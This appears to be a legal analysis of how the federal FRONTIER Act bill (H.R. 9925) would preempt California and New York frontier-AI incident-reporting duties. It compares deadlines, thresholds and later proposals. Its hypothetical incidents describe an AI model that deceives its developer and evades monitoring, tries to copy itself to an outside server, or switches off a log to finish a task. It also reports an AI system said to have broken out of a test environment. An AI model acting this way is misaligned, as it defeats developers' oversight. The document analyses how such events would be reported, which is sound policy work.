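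The word "enforce" helps developers less than it first appears. It often shows that Congress meant to cover existing laws, since a state cannot adopt a law twice. But the word also serves a purpose under the ordinary reading, because a court can stop a state from enforcing a law passed after the federal act more easily than it can stop a legislature from voting.

The states' textual argument is slightly stronger, but a judge who cared more about purpose could easily rule against them. Congress could settle the question with a cutoff date, as it did in 1998 when it banned taxes on internet access but exempted those that states already imposed and enforced.

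### What section 9 would save, and for how long

Under the bill, states could still enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI. A state could therefore still investigate the chemical attack as murder and require every business to give the emergency notice.

None of these exceptions covers the states' current reporting duties, which apply only to frontier developers. The exception for regulating deployment covers rules for deployers and users, and a frontier company that runs its own chatbot still counts as a developer. A state also could not preserve its reporting duty by making it a crime not to report an incident, as it could have under the House moratorium, because the bill mentions criminal law only as a way to regulate deployers and users.

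The ban has no end date, while the one in the June draft would have lasted three years. It could also cover models that fall outside the federal reporting duty meant to replace state law. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the federal system, could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power than the threshold, they would owe no federal report on those models. Section 9 would still stop states from requiring one, because it covers incidents involving any "AI model".

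The sponsors describe preemption as narrower than this. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan said that they had narrowed it to the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addresses, and that this answered the central concern of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that now backs the bill. The entries on transparency and audits are limited in that way. But the first half of the entry on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", wording that doesn't require a catastrophe. If a state required makers of medical AI to report dangerous misdiagnoses, a developer could claim that section 9 forbids the requirement. The heading "Frontier AI incident reporting" and the catastrophic tone of the examples should persuade a court to read the words more narrowly.

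### The three test incidents

For the existing duties, the results depend almost entirely on the meaning of "new", and hardly at all on the facts of the incident.

| | If "new" spares existing state duties | If it does not | Federal duty under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report, chemical attack | Survives | Blocked | Yes, within 72 hours |
| Incident report, hidden deception | Survives | Blocked | Yes, within 72 hours, if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
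| Incident report, weight theft | Survives, but due only after an injury | Blocked | Yes, within 72 hours of learning enough about the theft |
| Emergency notice | Survives | Blocked | Yes, within 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency |
| Internal-use summary | Survives | Blocked | Yes, every three months by default |
| Framework duty | Survives | Duty to publish blocked, duty to comply probably not | Yes, for large developers |

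The *hidden deception* is the only incident whose place on the list is debatable. The bill's example of losing control concerns a "deployed" model, and this one may not count because only the company's staff used it. But the examples follow the word "including", so they do not limit the general phrase, and a model that evades its developer's monitoring is a security incident by any normal standard. California had a decent chance of keeping the requirement to report this incident under the June draft, but under the July bill it would have to win the argument over the word "new".

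Blocking the state *emergency notice* would do less harm than it seems, because the federal notice is so similar. The federal notice must go to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction, which could be a state or city police force. It would also sometimes come sooner. If thieves stole a model's weights and announced an attack for the next day, the federal notice would be due immediately, but the state definitions would not yet apply because nobody had been hurt.

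If section 9 blocked the existing state duties, the bill would also keep the June draft's gap of up to 180 days before the federal channel for incident reports opens. The federal emergency notice would apply from the start because it does not depend on that channel.

### The federal report beside the state reports

If a state lost its own reporting duty, the federal bill would still require as much as either state does on most points, or more.

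| | H.R. 9925 | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | Reportable without injury | Only if death or injury results | Only if death or injury results |
| Loss of control | Reportable without injury | Only if death or injury results | Only if death or injury results |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Deception of the developer | If it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
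| What starts the deadline | Learning enough for a reasonable belief | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Office of Emergency Services | AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Contents | Date, reasons, internal use, and whatever a regulation adds | Date, reasons, internal use and a short statement | Same as California |
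| Emergency notice | 24 hours, to law enforcement | 24 hours, to law enforcement or a public safety agency | Same as California |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or on a schedule the Under Secretary accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million a day, for any frontier developer | $1 million, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, for large developers only |

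The bill's most important change is that it does not require an injury. In the announcement, its sponsor, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. She called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". California's officials decided that the Hugging Face hack fell below their threshold, but the bill would probably treat it as a loss of control. The bill does not define "loss of control", so developers and the Under Secretary would have to decide whether it also covers an agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a file.

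The bill fixes several faults in the June draft. It has separate items for an actual catastrophe and for deception by a model, and it no longer makes every failed safeguard reportable. It makes the internal-use summary mandatory. It removes the $50 million revenue threshold for incident reports, so a startup that trains a frontier model would have to file.

Large developers, which must provide the summary, are those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The states instead set the threshold at $500 million in revenue in a single year. The federal test would cover a company that had raised and spent $1 billion on AI development but had revenue just above $50 million. It would miss a company that had high revenue from other businesses and had trained a frontier model cheaply.

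The federal duty has a few gaps that the state duties lack. It covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A developer whose weights were stolen the day after training ended might argue that nobody had yet used the model in commerce. That argument would be weak if the company had trained and tested the model across several states, but stronger if it had done that work at a single site. Section 9's ban on state duties has no such limit, so the bill could in principle block the state report without requiring a federal one.

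As in the June draft, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports, but only under regulations that have no deadline. If those regulations were never issued, a state whose own reporting duty had been preempted might learn nothing about the hidden deception.

Developers might worry that their incident reports could become public. The bill exempts outside auditors' assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, the main federal public records law, but not incident reports. For those, developers would have to rely on the bill's general promise of confidentiality and on exemptions such as the one for confidential business information. California and New York explicitly exempt incident reports.

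### Would it satisfy the states' equivalence provisions?

California and New York can both let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. H.R. 9925 should meet this test. It covers every kind of incident on the states' lists, two of them more broadly, and its deadline is shorter than California's and the same as New York's. New York's deadline can also start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, but by then the developer must already have had enough facts for a reasonable belief. The federal emergency notice closely follows the states', and the bill's purpose is clearly to detect and reduce catastrophic risk.

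An official could cite two differences as reasons to refuse: the limit to models used in commerce and the treatment of weapons. The states' test for weapons is whether the model gave expert-level help, while the bill's test is whether its help was "not publicly available". Both tests should give the same result for the nerve agent, because people can't find step-by-step help with a particular batch of chemicals in a library. The bill's list of weapons also includes cyber weapons, which the states' lists do not. Neither difference seems large enough to justify a refusal.

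Designation would matter only if the existing state duties remained in force. If they did, a developer could send one report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, California would treat its own reporting section as satisfied, and New York would receive a copy. Illinois law would require the state to designate the federal rule. This would remove most of the duplication that worries developers without section 9 displacing any state duties.

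A developer chooses whether to comply through the designated federal rule and can stop doing so. This answers the possible objection that designation creates a new state requirement by making a breach of the federal rule a violation of state law. If the Under Secretary later raised the computing threshold and the federal rule no longer matched California's, California would have to withdraw the designation, and its original duty would apply again.

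### Trahan's revisions

On November 19, 2026, Trahan's office announced revisions that would reverse the bill's approach to state law. The federal standards would become a floor, leaving stricter state standards in force. The revisions would also extend incident reporting to near misses, models that deceive their developers, and incidents a developer should have known about.

Under a federal floor, states could keep adding to their reporting duties. New York's office could require follow-up reports on causes and remedies, and California's legislature could adopt the wider reporting that Newsom's officials recommended the day before Trahan's announcement. H.R. 9925 as introduced would block both, even on the reading of "new" most favorable to the states. But a floor would not provide the uniform national standard that Obernolte's office listed in July among the bill's aims.

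A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a model trying to copy itself to an outside server but being stopped by a firewall. Neither state would require a report of such an attempt unless the model had also deceived its developer in a sufficiently dangerous way. Washington State's tanker rules also covered near misses. Regulators value these reports because near misses usually far outnumber disasters, but the volume could overwhelm the office that has to read them.

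The change on deception could greatly affect whether hidden deception must be reported, depending on its wording. H.R. 9925 already covers deception, but only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, which is the hardest thing to show. If the revised duty dropped that condition, a developer would have to report whenever its model deceived it to get around the developer's controls. That would include trivial cases, such as a model switching off a log to finish a coding task faster.

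The broadest standard covers incidents that a developer *should have known about*. Suppose the company's logs recorded the deception in April, but nobody read them until August. Under this standard, the company could be in breach from the time a reasonably careful developer would have checked, whereas under California's present law, a company that never looks may never owe a report. This pressures developers to monitor their models, which brings the reporting duty much closer to a conduct rule. If federal law preempted state conduct rules but not reporting duties, a state that copied the standard would give developers a good argument that its duty was preempted.

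### When is a state rule "stricter"?

It is hard to tell which of two reporting duties is stricter unless one requires more in every respect. Suppose New York shortened its deadline to 24 hours but still required a report of stolen weights only after an injury, while the federal rule allowed 72 hours and covered every theft. New York would have the stricter deadline, but the federal rule would cover more thefts.

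A developer would want the court to compare the two laws as wholes. It could then argue that the federal rule is stricter because it covers far more incidents, so New York's duty is preempted. New York would answer that its own law is stricter because it gives companies only a third as long to report. No common measure exists for comparing a shorter deadline with broader coverage, so a court that picked either side would be making a policy choice that Congress had failed to make.

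The better method is to compare one provision at a time. New York's deadline is shorter than the federal one, so it stays in force for the incidents New York covers. New York's list of incidents is narrower, but this leaves no gap because the federal rule covers the rest. Federal health privacy rules work roughly this way, since they preserve individual state provisions that protect patients' records more strictly.

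Suppose the developer in the weight theft example learns on March 2 that thieves have copied its model. It must report the theft to the federal government by March 5, but it does not yet have to report to New York. If it learns on June 11 that someone was injured as a result, it must report to New York by June 12. The developer can easily comply with both laws, and each government gets the information its own law requires.

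A federal floor could threaten existing state duties more than ones states might pass later. California's 15-day report is slower than the federal one and covers fewer incidents, so it is hard to see how it is stricter in any respect. If Congress preserved only stricter state rules, California could lose its reporting duty until the legislature tightened it. New York's 72-hour deadline would only match the July bill's. Both states could argue that reporting to two governments is stricter than reporting to one, but a developer would call that duplication.

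A federal floor works less well for incident reporting than for the minimum wage. A state minimum wage below the federal one does little harm, because an employer that pays the federal wage automatically satisfies the state's as well. But a report filed with the federal government does not automatically reach California officials. Congress could avoid this problem by providing that the act displaces a state reporting duty only if a developer cannot comply with both the state and federal requirements. Otherwise, California could designate the federal rule under its equivalence provision, although it would then have to get the reports from the Commerce Department.

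A floor would not rule out implied preemption entirely, since a state still could not demand details that federal rules classify. But the broader argument from *Locke* would be very hard to make under a law that expressly allows states to require more.

### The Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act

In September, news reports described a Senate draft that would take the opposite approach and override state AI laws. A clause in those terms would displace the incident report, the emergency notice and the framework duty, since all three come from laws written specifically for AI. For the same reason, an exception for generally applicable laws would not preserve them. Only an express exception for reports or emergencies would be likely to.

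On the same day as Trahan's announcement, two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, joined the Republican Celeste Maloy in outlining a bill that would set a federal floor instead. They called it the SAFE AI Act, short for the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require frontier companies to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

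Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", which would let states adopt "stronger protections". A developer might argue that "protections" means only rules on conduct, because a report protects nobody by itself. California could answer by citing its legislature's finding that timely reports are essential to public safety. Maloy said that the bill leaves room for states "to set safeguards of their own". This is broader than Jacobs's description, because a state's own safeguard need not be stronger than a federal one. The final text could follow either description, and the choice would determine whether California's slower and narrower reporting requirement would survive preemption.

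Earlier in the year, the White House had opposed a Utah bill on AI safety and incident reporting. Maloy, a Utah Republican, was now backing a federal bill that would let the state try again.

### The position in Congress

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and they had reached very different stages.

| | What is public | Stage | Effect on state incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
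| H.R. 9925 | Full text and a summary | In committee | Blocks new duties, and possibly existing ones |
| Trahan's revisions | A release and a summary | Announced November 19 | Keeps stricter duties |
| Senate draft | News reports from September | Draft | Would override them, unless an exception applies |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Bill still to come | Keeps stronger protections |

H.R. 9925 is the only one of the four with a bill number. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan records no further action. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, sought a September committee vote and new language on keeping models contained.

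Trahan pressed the Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the bill on its return from the August recess. She called the existing federal approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", according to *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (Whitford, 2026). Two weeks later she and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately. Other AI bills had also stalled. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer and none had reached the floor.

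Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now, who supported the bill, had called it imperfect but "the strongest federal frontier bill to date", according to Capitol Releases. Subramanyam had stressed in the July announcement that it could pass in this Congress.

The FRONTIER Act has little chance left of passing in the current Congress, which ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill not passed by then expires. Obernolte and Trahan, or either of them alone, would have to reintroduce the act under a new number, and it would go back to committee. Trahan could include her revisions from the start. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would lose less because they have no bill pending. Before January 3, congressional leaders could still attach a preemption clause to a larger bill that has to pass, as Republicans tried to do with the defense bill in 2025.

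Republicans will also no longer control both chambers of Congress from January. The majority in each chamber chooses the committee chairs and decides which bills get a vote, so a clause that overrides state laws without replacing them will be harder to pass. The change does not guarantee a federal floor. Both Democrats and Republicans sponsored H.R. 9925 with its restrictions on states, and Trahan herself praised the bill's "single, clear national standard" in July.

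President Trump will still be able to veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. His March recommendations asked Congress to displace burdensome state AI laws and to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI. On a generous reading, H.R. 9925 might meet the request for no new body, because its Under Secretary would sit inside an existing department. A federal floor that let California and New York keep tightening their rules would be much harder to reconcile with the request to displace burdensome state laws.

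The timing slightly favors the states. New York's reporting duty takes effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress meets. If a later Congress revived section 9 and kept the word "new", New York could point to a duty already in force, with developers registered and a portal open for their reports.
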